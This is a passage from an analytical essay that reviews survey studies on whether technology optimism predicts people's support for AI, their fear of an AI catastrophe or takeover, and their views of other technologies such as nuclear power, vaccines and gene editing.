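The concern score covers eight scenarios. On average, respondents were most concerned about faked photos and audio that could influence an election (5.34 out of 7) and AI-generated scams (5.26). They were less concerned about losing a satisfying job (4.56), kindergarten children who prefer robots to people (4.47), robots that become sentient (4.42), over-policing (4.29), treatment by a robot doctor (4.27) and robots that care for the elderly (4.00).

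Palm and colleagues analysed only the average of these eight ratings. Supporters of free innovation might therefore worry less about all eight concerns, or they might worry much less about robot carers but as much as other people about faked election material. The eight concerns were about as loosely related as those in the Clearer Thinking survey, so a view that predicts the average could easily fail to predict some of them.

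The questions overlap here too, because both statements about innovation mention AI or its effects. They therefore measure a view about AI policy rather than a general outlook on technology. The question about science is a better test, and its coefficients are smaller for approval but identical for concern. Moving from one end of its scale to the other is associated with about 1.3 points more support for developing AI.

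### Techno-skepticism in 2021

Earlier evidence concerns the opposite outlook, techno-skepticism, which is general unease about new technology and distrust of the motives behind it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys from April and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The surveys covered 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a master's-level AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students already worked in technical jobs, and the researchers treated them as experts.

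Techno-skepticism was measured with four statements, including "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". The other two were about worry over where technology is leading and the idea that its makers care more about profit than people's lives. None mentioned AI, and respondents answered them before AI came up in the survey, so thoughts about AI were less likely to influence the answers than in Palm and colleagues' survey. Someone who disagrees with all four statements is not necessarily an optimist, because a person can be comfortable with technology and still expect little from it.

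O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured three other "cultural values". Individualism is the view that people should secure their own well-being without interference from society. Egalitarianism is support for more equality between groups, such as those defined by race, gender or wealth. Risk aversion is a general dislike of taking chances.

They then fitted a structural equation model to the general public's answers. One part of the model treats each cultural value as a factor underlying the answers to four statements, which filters out some of the noise in those answers. The other part is a set of paths between variables, which the researchers choose in advance. In this study, paths ran from demographic characteristics and cultural values to two beliefs, that AI benefits the respondent and that it benefits society. Further paths ran from all of these to three opinions: that people should use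 AI, that it should be carefully managed and that the government should regulate it. Fitting the model meant finding the path strengths that best reproduced the correlations in the data.

An invented example shows what the paths add to an ordinary regression. Suppose one standard deviation more techno-skepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.4, and each unit of perceived benefit raises support for using AI by 0.5. The indirect effect of techno-skepticism on support is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20. If a direct path adds another −0.15, the total effect is −0.35. If each unit of perceived benefit raised support for regulation by only 0.05, the indirect effect on regulation would be −0.02, so any sizeable effect of techno-skepticism on views about regulation would have to come through a direct path.

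In the real data, techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI. To test how much the four cultural values mattered together, the researchers refitted the model without any paths from the values to the five outcomes. This model fit clearly worse and explained much less of the variance in four of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Variance explained with cultural values | Variance explained without them |
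|---|---|---|
| AI benefits me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI benefits society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| People should use AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The figure for using AI hardly changed, probably because perceived benefit was still in the model and predicts support for use very well. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about that figure because the model fitted that outcome poorly. The other figures show that cultural values were useful predictors, but these figures combine all four values, so techno-skepticism alone would account for only part of the difference.

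The model's arrows also reflect an assumption that outlook shapes opinions about AI and never the reverse. A model with different arrows could fit the same data equally well. The assumption was reasonable in 2021, when few people had thought much about AI. It is more doubtful today because over a billion people use AI, and some may judge technology in general by it.

### Perceived benefit and support for regulation

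People who saw benefits in AI were much more likely to support its use, but seeing benefits made little difference to whether they wanted it regulated. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the paths from perceived benefit to support for AI's use, government regulation and careful management, the variance explained fell only from 20.1 to 19.0 per cent for regulation and from 23.5 to 22.0 per cent for careful management.

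Older and more conservative Americans saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less keen on having the government regulate it. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI and supported its use more, but were also more likely to want it regulated. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that support for governing AI depends less on dislike of AI than on broader views about regulation, which are related to political orientation and individualism.

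The clearest example is the students, who on average scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI, on a five-point scale, and were less techno-skeptical. Yet their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points, which is not statistically significant, and they were more in favour of careful management. They were also younger, richer and mostly male, so their training may not be the only reason they were more enthusiastic. But if enthusiasm for AI strongly reduced the wish to regulate it, the gap in support for regulation should have been much larger.

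Later studies also suggest that views on regulation depend on different factors from views of AI itself. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others. The belief that AI will make life easier was the strongest influence on whether people saw AI as an opportunity, but support for legal requirements depended mostly on whether people thought existing European Union rules went far enough. The relationship between age and support for regulation may also vary by country. Older people were more supportive in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, whereas older Americans were less supportive in the 2021 survey.

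Support for more regulation of AI is now so common in the United States that it must include many people who expect good things from the technology. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent thought it had done too much. In the same survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. Because 65 and 57 add up to 122, at least 22 per cent of Americans must hold both views.

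### AI compared with other technologies

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked about five other technologies: nuclear power, genetically modified food, vaccines, synthetic biology and coal-burning power plants. Respondents rated each from "risks significantly outweigh benefits" to "benefits significantly outweigh risks". The researchers then compared how the four cultural values predicted these ratings with how they predicted support for six uses of AI (policing, automating work, medicine, self-driving cars, personalised content and weapons).

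Within AI, the patterns were fairly consistent. Techno-skeptics tended to be less supportive of AI and individualists more supportive, among both the public and the students. The students distinguished more sharply between technologies and between uses of AI, while the public gave similar answers about most uses. This would fit the idea that people with less knowledge rely more on a general impression. However, older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and weapons.

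Egalitarians and cautious people were more supportive of AI in this survey, although in earlier research both groups tended to be more skeptical of new technologies. Egalitarians among the public were also more supportive of AI weapons, but egalitarian students were less supportive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may see automated systems as a check on unfair hierarchies, and that people may have noticed the survey's remark that AI weapons would keep soldiers out of danger.

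If AI does appeal to people who distrust other technologies, a general attitude to technology cannot by itself explain views of AI. But the surprising results may partly come from the method. The final survey used only positively worded statements to measure egalitarianism and individualism, because reversed ones were unreliable in pilot tests. Respondents who agree with almost anything would therefore score high on both egalitarianism and support for AI. This could also help explain why egalitarians and individualists, who usually disagree about technology, both expected to benefit from AI. However, removing the least attentive respondents made only minor differences to the overall results.

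The result for risk aversion has another possible explanation. The analysis compares people who are equally techno-skeptical, so it already accounts for any fear of technology. The remaining caution concerns other parts of life, and people who are cautious in this way may like the idea of a computer that spots diseases early. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues similarly conclude that risk aversion and techno-skepticism measured largely separate things.

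The comparison between technologies was exploratory, and the questions did not match exactly. Respondents said whether they supported the use of AI, but for the other technologies they weighed risks against benefits. A person may think the benefits of nuclear power outweigh its risks and still oppose building more of it. Asking the same question about every technology is a fairer test, and Večkalov and colleagues (2023) have compared attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing.

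### None of these studies asked about catastrophe

None of the three studies asked people whether they expected AI to cause a catastrophe. The World Values Survey question concerns humanity as a whole, but the only answers it offers are "good" and "bad". Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases, but also gives it a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, might well choose "good". The nearest item in Palm and colleagues' survey was about robots becoming sentient, which concerned 22 per cent of people extremely, but sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI catastrophe. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included a statement closer in meaning, that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable, but they used it to measure techno-skepticism and not as an opinion to be explained.

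It may seem safe to fill this gap by reasoning that optimists like AI, that people who like AI fear it less, and that optimists must therefore fear a catastrophe less. Correlations do not combine in this way unless they are very strong. Say optimism has a correlation of 0.50 with liking AI, and liking AI has a correlation of −0.50 with fear of catastrophe. The correlation between optimism and fear could then be anywhere between

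(0.50 × −0.50) ± √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = −0.25 ± 0.75,

that is, between −1.00 and 0.50. Optimists might fear a catastrophe much less than other people do, or somewhat more. Only a survey that measures both optimism and fear of catastrophe in the same people can narrow that range.

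## Do technology optimists worry less about an AI catastrophe?

Technology optimists probably worry a little less than other people about an AI catastrophe, but there seems to be no good direct test of this in a representative sample. Some published studies cover AI takeover but measure something other than technology optimism. Others measure something closer to optimism but cover milder harms.

### People who enjoy technology

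For *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. Most participants disagreed with the survey's p(doom) statements, which included "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

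Despite the name, these statements measure worry and not probability, and the first is not specifically about catastrophe at all.

Participants who scored higher on the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably. So did agreeable people and those with better "social health", which Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes as social competence, sociability and self-esteem. Neurotic and lonely people tended to view AI's impact less favourably.

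This is only weak evidence that technology optimists worry less about catastrophe. The affinity scale measures interest in technology, not optimism about it. People can also view AI's large-scale impact favourably and still have some fear of a takeover. Temperament might explain part of the link, since anxious people may both enjoy technology less and worry more in general.

The answers from Guingrich and Graziano's participants are also old. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 and found that worry about AI's negative effects had increased since April and June 2023. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the argument about extinction had spread well beyond specialists. Many of Guingrich and Graziano's participants probably hadn't thought much about an AI takeover, so they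 may have relied on their general feelings about technology. People who have since heard the arguments might rely on those feelings less.

Another survey of the public from the same months had very different results. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, weighted to match the census. It concluded that Americans were very concerned about threats from AI, including existential ones. The wording was different, with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but the source of the participants may also have affected the results.

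In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from other panels in late 2024. The Prolific participants saw less threat from AI. They were also much more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the others). But the measured differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap in perceived threat, so weighting a Prolific sample by these characteristics would not make it representative.

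A sample like this can also distort correlations. People who dislike technology are presumably less likely to join a website for online studies, so optimism scores will vary less on Prolific than in the country as a whole. If the true correlation between optimism and worry is −0.30 and optimism scores in the sample have 70 per cent of the national spread, the expected correlation in the sample is only about −0.21.

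### Fear of the technological singularity

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured fear of something closer to loss of control. It defines the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Its fear scale has seven statements, including "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality" and one about AI becoming uncontrollable.

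The 159 participants, also American and recruited through Prolific, rated AI on four scales, such as bad to good. Their average rating was slightly favourable, at 4.79 out of 7, but their average fear of the singularity was also slightly above the midpoint, at 3.38 out of 5.

The table shows how three other answers correlated with this fear. The last two columns convert each correlation into the share of people whose fear would be above the median, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

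| Measure | Correlation with fear | Variance explained | Fearful among the higher-scoring half | Fearful among the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feelings about the singularity | −0.58 | 34% | 30% | 70% |
| Liking AI | −0.30 | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Using AI | −0.11 | 1% | 46% | 54% |

The correlation for using AI was not statistically significant. The small number of participants also makes each figure quite uncertain. For example, the true correlation between liking AI and fearing the singularity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.43 to −0.15.

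Liking AI is a surprisingly weak predictor of this fear. Measurement error doesn't explain this, because both scales had reliabilities of about 0.95, and correcting for it only changes the correlation from −0.30 to −0.32. The questions also overlap, since one of the four ratings of AI ran from "dangerous" to "safe", which should make the correlation stronger.

Fear also adds almost nothing to predictions of who likes AI once feelings about the singularity are known. Fear correlated at −0.58 with those feelings, which correlated at 0.57 with liking AI. In a regression based on these correlations, the coefficient is 0.60 for feelings and 0.05 for fear. Among people who feel equally good about the singularity, the more fearful ones like AI about as much as the others. Coelho and colleagues' own structural equation model gives fear a positive total effect on liking AI, probably because the fear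 and feelings scales overlap so closely. They conclude that fears about the singularity do not always translate into negative attitudes toward AI.

The study did not measure general attitudes to technology. The closest measure was whether participants could program, and programmers were not significantly less afraid than the others. This does little to support the idea that enjoying technology protects people from such fears, although a sample of 159 could easily miss a small difference. Men were less afraid than women, so any study of optimism and fear should control for gender. Otherwise optimism could seem to predict low fear only because men are more often optimists.

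### AI pessimism aversion

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) introduces AI pessimism aversion, an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. The concept seems to combine optimism and low concern. In an international sample of 543 people, it overlapped strongly with single-question measures of positive and negative attitudes to AI.

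The study cannot show whether optimists are less concerned, because neglect of danger is part of the definition of pessimism aversion. High scorers should therefore report less concern about AI almost automatically. The concept is also about AI, not technology in general. Someone who has studied the arguments for catastrophe and rejected them might get the same score as someone who prefers not to think about them, although only the second is averse to pessimism in the ordinary sense.

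People who felt in charge of their own lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link. Stavrova and colleagues found that belief in progress also goes with a sense of personal control. Feeling in control might therefore make people both optimistic about technology and relaxed about AI, without either view causing the other. The researchers who studied pessimism aversion had expected cautious people to be less inclined to ignore AI's dangers, but risk aversion was largely unrelated to pessimism aversion.

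### Surveys that come close

The best recent evidence from a representative sample is about risk in general. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and divided them into three groups by their view of the "cultural authority of science". This index combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Only the last of these is technology optimism.

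| View of AI | Low on the index | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely beneficial for society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Very or extremely risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| Supports research involving AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |

People who scored high on the index were about twice as likely as those who scored low to expect great benefits from AI, but nearly as likely to see great risks. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone could explain the 4.5-point gap in perceived risk between the high and low groups. The moderate group saw the least risk, so a single correlation would describe the pattern poorly.

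These percentages don't control for other factors, and trust in scientists may be masking an effect of optimism. People who trust scientists might take AI researchers' warnings more seriously, which could offset the reassurance they get from thinking well of technology. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "risky for society" means. Even so, the survey gives good reason to doubt that favourable views of science and technology greatly reduce concern.

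Attitudes to technology are more clearly related to worry about jobs. In *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, a paper in a student journal, Banerjee (2026) analysed answers from 1,074 people in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Among those who strongly agreed that technology brings opportunities, 59 per cent were worried about AI replacing workers, according to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026). The figure was 73 per cent among those who simply agreed and 87 per cent among those who disagreed, though only 35 people disagreed.

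Part of this link may come from the wording of the questions, since anyone who interprets "opportunities" as jobs is answering two versions of the same question, one about technology and one about AI. The results for other kinds of familiarity were mixed. People comfortable with driverless cars worried less about jobs, while frequent internet users worried more.

Other surveys cover extinction but not technology in general. In a 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked people whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The survey was a one-off supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run since 2021. Its questions closest to technology optimism were about science fiction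 and about uploading human minds into computers.

People who saw more existential risk in AI tended to trust it less and feel fewer positive emotions toward it. But respondents who thought that reality matches science fiction saw slightly more risk while also trusting AI more and feeling more positive emotions toward it. An outlook can therefore accompany both more enthusiasm and more fear, and technology optimism could conceivably do the same. The 2021 wave, described in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, measured psychological tendencies such as anthropomorphising technology, but these were used to predict moral concern for AI systems.

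An early survey of 2,000 Americans, which Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019 for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, has a similar gap. They predicted support for AI from characteristics such as age, education, income and programming experience, but not from any general view of technology. They also asked about high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically useful tasks. Support for developing AI had a correlation of 0.61 with support for developing this more advanced kind, so the two shared only 37 per cent of their variance. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for the advanced kind. Even before ChatGPT, then, people judged more powerful AI somewhat differently from ordinary AI.

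People who expected a better outcome from high-level machine intelligence tended to support its development more (correlation 0.69). This result does not show whether technology optimists expect better outcomes than other people.

One survey question covers both technology optimism and concern about AI, but it combines them in a single choice, so researchers can't use it to study how the two are related. Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* reports that 49 per cent of American adults saw AI as the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, while another 49 per cent chose the other option, that AI is very different from earlier technologies and a threat. Neither answer fits people who believe in progress but regard AI as a dangerous exception, or people who think AI is nothing new because technology has always been harmful.

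A small piece of evidence points in the opposite direction. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* used a scale to measure how much people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. As expected, people with more negative attitudes to AI scored higher. But among women in the Serbian sample, positive attitudes also predicted higher scores. The researchers suggest that people who like AI may know more about it, including its risks. The result appeared in only one subgroup, so it may well be a coincidence.

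### How strong the link is likely to be

A rough estimate is possible if technology optimism lowers fear only by making people like AI. In the secular and liberal countries that Flanders and Nungsari studied, the link between optimism and a favourable view of AI corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between liking AI and fearing the singularity. The correlation between optimism and fear would then be

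0.3 × −0.30 = −0.09.

Optimism would explain less than 1 per cent of the variance in fear. About 47 per cent of the more optimistic half of the public would have above-median fear, compared with 53 per cent of the less optimistic half.

This combines results from different populations and questions, and the assumption behind it may be wrong. Optimists who dislike AI might still trust engineers to keep it under control, which would make the link stronger. But optimists might also expect AI to become very powerful sooner than others do, which could weaken or even reverse the link.

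The true correlation is unlikely to be much stronger than −0.30, because people's opinions of vaccines, computers and aeroplanes probably don't predict their fear of advanced AI better than their opinions of AI do. But even a correlation of −0.20 would be useful, because other characteristics also predict concern poorly. In Clearer Thinking's survey, a regression explained only 8 per cent of the variance in overall concern about AI, and the only notable predictors were being a woman and being spiritual. Optimism with a correlation of −0.20 would explain 4 per cent by itself.

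### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty or expense. They could ask a representative panel to respond to the four scientific optimism statements from Folk and colleagues and to questions about named technologies other than AI, then ask the same people about AI a few weeks later. A sample of 2,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.04 for a correlation near zero, compared with about 0.16 for the 159 people in Coelho and colleagues' study.

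The second questionnaire should start with an open question, before any mention of AI. For example, the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys ask people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and record whether they name AI. Researchers could then see whether optimism predicts low concern even among people who name AI, or only among those who don't.

Researchers would then ask respondents separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much it worries them. These questions should distinguish the possible causes, because "doom" covers both criminals using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. An optimist might trust engineers to build controllable AI but still worry that criminals will misuse it. Researchers should also ask the same respondents whether they like AI and whether they want more regulation, with enough questions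 on each subject to make the scores about equally reliable.

The analysis would need to control for gender, anxiety, a sense of personal control, and trust in scientists and technology companies. It should also control for beliefs about the end of the world. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that Matthew Billet and colleagues found these beliefs to be common in the United States and to influence how people respond to global threats. Someone who expects the world to end soon for religious reasons might give AI extinction a high probability whatever they think of technology.

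Existing surveys could provide much of this at little extra cost. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025, along with a new supplement, and a future wave would need only a few more questions about technology in general. To find out whether optimism reduces fear or fear reduces optimism, researchers would have to interview the same people more than once, ideally before and after a period when AI risk was prominent in the news. If optimism reduces fear, the most optimistic people should end that period less worried than people who started out equally worried but less optimistic.

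## Does the same disposition predict views of other risky technologies?

If technology optimism is a general disposition, someone who expects technology to do good should tend to think well of nuclear power, vaccines and genetically modified crops as well as AI. People's judgements of different technologies should therefore be positively correlated.

Statisticians would look for a common factor behind people's judgements of different technologies. An answer's correlation with that factor is called its loading. If nothing else connects two answers, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose the factor is general optimism, and the loadings are 0.6 for approval of gene editing, 0.5 for approval of nuclear power and 0.4 for approval of AI. Approval of AI would then have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with approval of gene editing and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 with approval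 of nuclear power. Optimism would explain 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the variance in approval of AI, and the other 84 per cent would be specific to AI or noise.

A real disposition can therefore produce quite small correlations. It is also compatible with large differences in how popular the technologies are, since none of the correlations would change if everybody rated AI exactly two points lower.

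Support and caution may also be separate factors, even for a single technology. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* found that support for gene editing and caution about it formed two factors with a correlation of −0.46, so they shared only about 21 per cent of their variance. A disposition that makes people support a technology might have a weaker effect on how much they worry about it.

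### Worldviews and three new technologies

In *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2023) asked 614 people in two Dutch samples about AI, human gene editing and nanotechnology. They tested several parts of people's worldviews together to see which predicted skepticism about each technology.

Spiritual people were more skeptical of all three technologies. CORDIS's *Why such distrust in science?*, a European Union news article about the study, explains that spirituality here covers beliefs and practices that dismiss both religious and scientific authority and treat personal experience as a source of knowledge. Spiritual people had less faith in science, which helped to explain their skepticism. People who disliked tampering with nature were also more skeptical of all three. Political ideology made no difference, according to the University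 of Amsterdam (2023).

These results suggest that attitudes to AI have something in common with attitudes to quite different technologies. They also fit Clearer Thinking's finding that spiritual Americans were more concerned about AI. But a shared predictor may connect two attitudes only weakly. If spirituality correlated at −0.30 with approval of both AI and nanotechnology, it would by itself produce a correlation of only 0.09 between the two attitudes.

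Religiosity consistently predicted skepticism only about human gene editing. Beliefs about a particular subject can also matter more than general trust. DuBois and colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 American adults about genomic medicine, according to the editorial *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*. Acceptance of evolution and a moral commitment to promoting health within spiritual communities predicted support better than education, party or general trust in institutions did.

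The Dutch study measured skepticism, not fear of catastrophe. Someone might object to AI as unnatural without expecting it to kill anybody.

### Vaccines, crops and climate change

*Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries* (Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, shows how much the predictors can differ between subjects. It analysed answers from 5,973 people on climate change, vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution. Each subject had one statement, such as "Vaccinations cause autism" or "Genetic modification of foods is a safe and reliable technology". Five more statements measured general faith in science.

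The table shows how many points skepticism rose or fell on a 1-to-7 scale for each extra point on the predictor. The regressions controlled for the other predictors as well as age and gender, and left out China, where the researchers had not asked about spirituality. Brackets mark coefficients that were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Predictor | Climate change | Vaccines | Genetic modification | Evolution |
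|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in science | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Scientific literacy | (−0.04) | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Political conservatism | 0.14 | 0.05 | (−0.04) | 0.06 |
| Religious orthodoxy | (0.03) | (0.02) | (0.05) | 0.36 |
| Belief that companies corrupt science | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | (0.00) |

Faith in science is the only predictor here that was clearly associated with less skepticism about all four subjects, as a general disposition should be. Moving from the lowest to the highest possible faith in science went with about 1.4 points less skepticism about genetic modification, but only 0.6 points less about vaccines.

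Most of the other predictors applied more narrowly. Religious orthodoxy mattered for evolution but hardly at all for the other topics. Conservatism mattered most for climate change, especially in the United States and Canada. Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* similarly reports that Americans' politics are strongly linked to their views on climate and energy, and less so to their views on biomedical, food safety and space issues.

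The results for corporate influence fit the idea of a general disposition least well. People who thought companies corrupt science were more skeptical of genetically modified food and vaccines but less skeptical of climate change. They may have been thinking of seed and drug companies when they considered food and vaccines, and of oil companies when they considered climate change. Techno-skepticism includes distrust of motives, so techno-skeptics might also be wary of one technology and relaxed about another, depending on who they think profits from it.

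The same people could also hold very different views of two technologies. Average skepticism was 4.57 for genetic modification and 1.86 for vaccines. France was the most skeptical country on genetic modification (5.72), but none of the predictors helped explain which French people were skeptical. Perhaps opposition to modified food is so common there that it no longer depends on a person's wider outlook.

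This study is only indirect evidence about technology optimism. Evolution and climate change are not technologies, and Rutjens and colleagues did not ask about AI. Their faith in science scale includes the statement that science is the most efficient way to reach the truth, which is closer to the scientism that Folk and colleagues separated from scientific optimism. About two thirds of the participants were men. The study also used a single statement for each topic, which gives noisy scores and probably made the links look weaker than they are.

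### Risks that technology causes and risks it may cure

Climate change also differs from AI in that people hope technology will help solve it. Gardezi and Arbuckle (2018) studied this hope in *Techno-Optimism and Farmers’ Attitudes Toward Climate Change Adaptation*, a survey of nearly 5,000 corn and soybean farmers in the American Midwest. They defined techno-optimism as the belief that human ingenuity, through better science and technology, will eventually remedy most threats to human well-being. More optimistic farmers supported adapting to climate change less and were more inclined to delay doing so.

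The farmers may have had good reasons for what looks like complacency. The blog post *The use value and truth value of techno optimism* (2019) points out that corn and soybean yields rose over the previous decade even as the weather became more variable. It also cites another analysis of the Midwestern survey, by Mase, Gramig and colleagues, in which 64 per cent of farmers were already using conservation practices in their fields to manage weather and climate risks. A farmer who has coped with ten difficult seasons could reasonably decide to wait before doing more. Optimists about AI can't draw on similar experience, because nobody has yet had to keep a superhuman AI system under control.

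The post also objects to a second definition that Gardezi and Arbuckle used, in which techno-optimists minimise or deny the need for large-scale social, economic and political change. This definition has the same problem as AI pessimism aversion. If people count as optimists partly because they see no need for major change, it is unsurprising that they are less eager to act.

The farmers were mainly optimistic about remedies, so their optimism resembles the techno-fix attitudes in the Swiss GATT study. In that study, people who were techno-optimists in a broader sense were more concerned about climate change. It is even harder to predict whether optimists will be more or less concerned about a risk that technology causes, because they may both trust safeguards more and expect more powerful technology.

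These two beliefs can cancel out if people judge a risk by multiplying the chance that a danger arises by the chance that nobody contains it.

| Risk | Person | Danger arises | Nobody contains it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Optimist | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Climate change | Pessimist | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| AI | Optimist | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| AI | Pessimist | 20% | 30% | 6% |

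These invented people agree about the danger from climate change and differ only about the remedy, so the optimist sees half as much risk. On AI, the optimist thinks AI is three times as likely to become dangerously powerful, but only a third as likely to go uncontained if it does. Their estimates of the overall AI risk are therefore the same, and a survey of people like them would find no link between optimism and concern about AI.

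Many technologies belong on both sides of this distinction. Nuclear reactors can have accidents, but they produce electricity with low carbon emissions. An AI system might help people cure diseases or create new ones. Someone's overall opinion of such a technology therefore reveals little about how large they think its worst risk is.

### Where AI ranks among other technologies

Surveys that ask the same question about many technologies show whether people single out AI. One of the largest is the European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), a Eurobarometer survey. In September and October 2024, interviewers asked 34,207 people in the European Union and eight other countries whether they expected each of nine technologies to improve life, worsen it or have no effect over the next 20 years.

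| Technology | Positive effect (EU) | Change since 2021, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 87% | Not asked in 2021 |
| Information and communication technology | 79% | −3 |
| Vaccines and combatting infectious diseases | 77% | −9 |
| Nanotechnology | 76% | +3 |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 73% | +2 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 67% | −3 |
| Space exploration | 65% | −4 |
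| Nuclear energy | 56% | +10 |
| AI | 55% | −6 |

AI came last, at 55 per cent, just behind nuclear energy. Yet 83 per cent of EU citizens thought that science and technology have a positive influence on society overall. So at least 28 per cent (83 minus 55) thought well of science and technology in general but did not expect AI to have a positive effect, although some of them may have expected no effect or had no opinion.

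Europeans rated AI 24 points below information and communication technology, so they did not treat it as just another kind of computing. Daamen and colleagues had found that people grouped computers separately from nuclear energy, and AI's score is now much closer to nuclear energy's. But similar totals don't prove that the same people doubt both. If support for each is about 55 per cent, the supporters could be almost the same people or overlap very little.

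Opinions of these technologies also moved in different directions. Nuclear energy gained ten points in three years, while AI lost six and vaccines lost nine. The Commission advises caution about these changes because many countries had used online interviews in 2021. But a change of method that made answers more negative in general would not easily explain why nuclear energy became more popular. Events and arguments about a particular technology seem to matter a good deal.

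National results suggest both a general outlook on technology and opinions about particular technologies. Romania had the lowest share of positive answers in the EU for seven of the nine technologies, including AI (40 per cent), which could reflect a general pessimism. The French were also unusually doubtful about AI (44 per cent positive), but 66 per cent expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect. Greeks were the most positive in the EU about space exploration (76 per cent) and among the least positive about nuclear energy (43 per cent). Because these are national averages, they can't show whether individuals who favour one technology tend to favour the others, which would require correlations between each person's answers.

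Attitudes also differ between uses of AI. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed a 2024 survey from 29 countries. Roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57 per cent were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with having a robot operate on them. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery. Concern was highest in the Philippines on all three questions.

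More than 93 per cent of the variation in those answers was between people in the same country, so national culture explains little of it. Personal dispositions could explain much of the remaining variation, but so could careless answers or differences in work, knowledge and experience.

AI's standing with the public may have worsened since 2024, at least in the United States. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. These figures are not directly comparable with the European ones, because the Eurobarometer question did not offer that middle answer.

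### How much of the judgement is particular to AI

People's general outlook matters for their views of AI, but they seem to judge AI mostly on its own. Faith in science is related to people's views in a similar way across many subjects, and Flanders and Nungsari conclude that belief in the benefits of science carries over to AI in most settings. But AI is much less popular than science and technology as a whole, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that some groups who tend to distrust new technologies were relatively supportive of AI.

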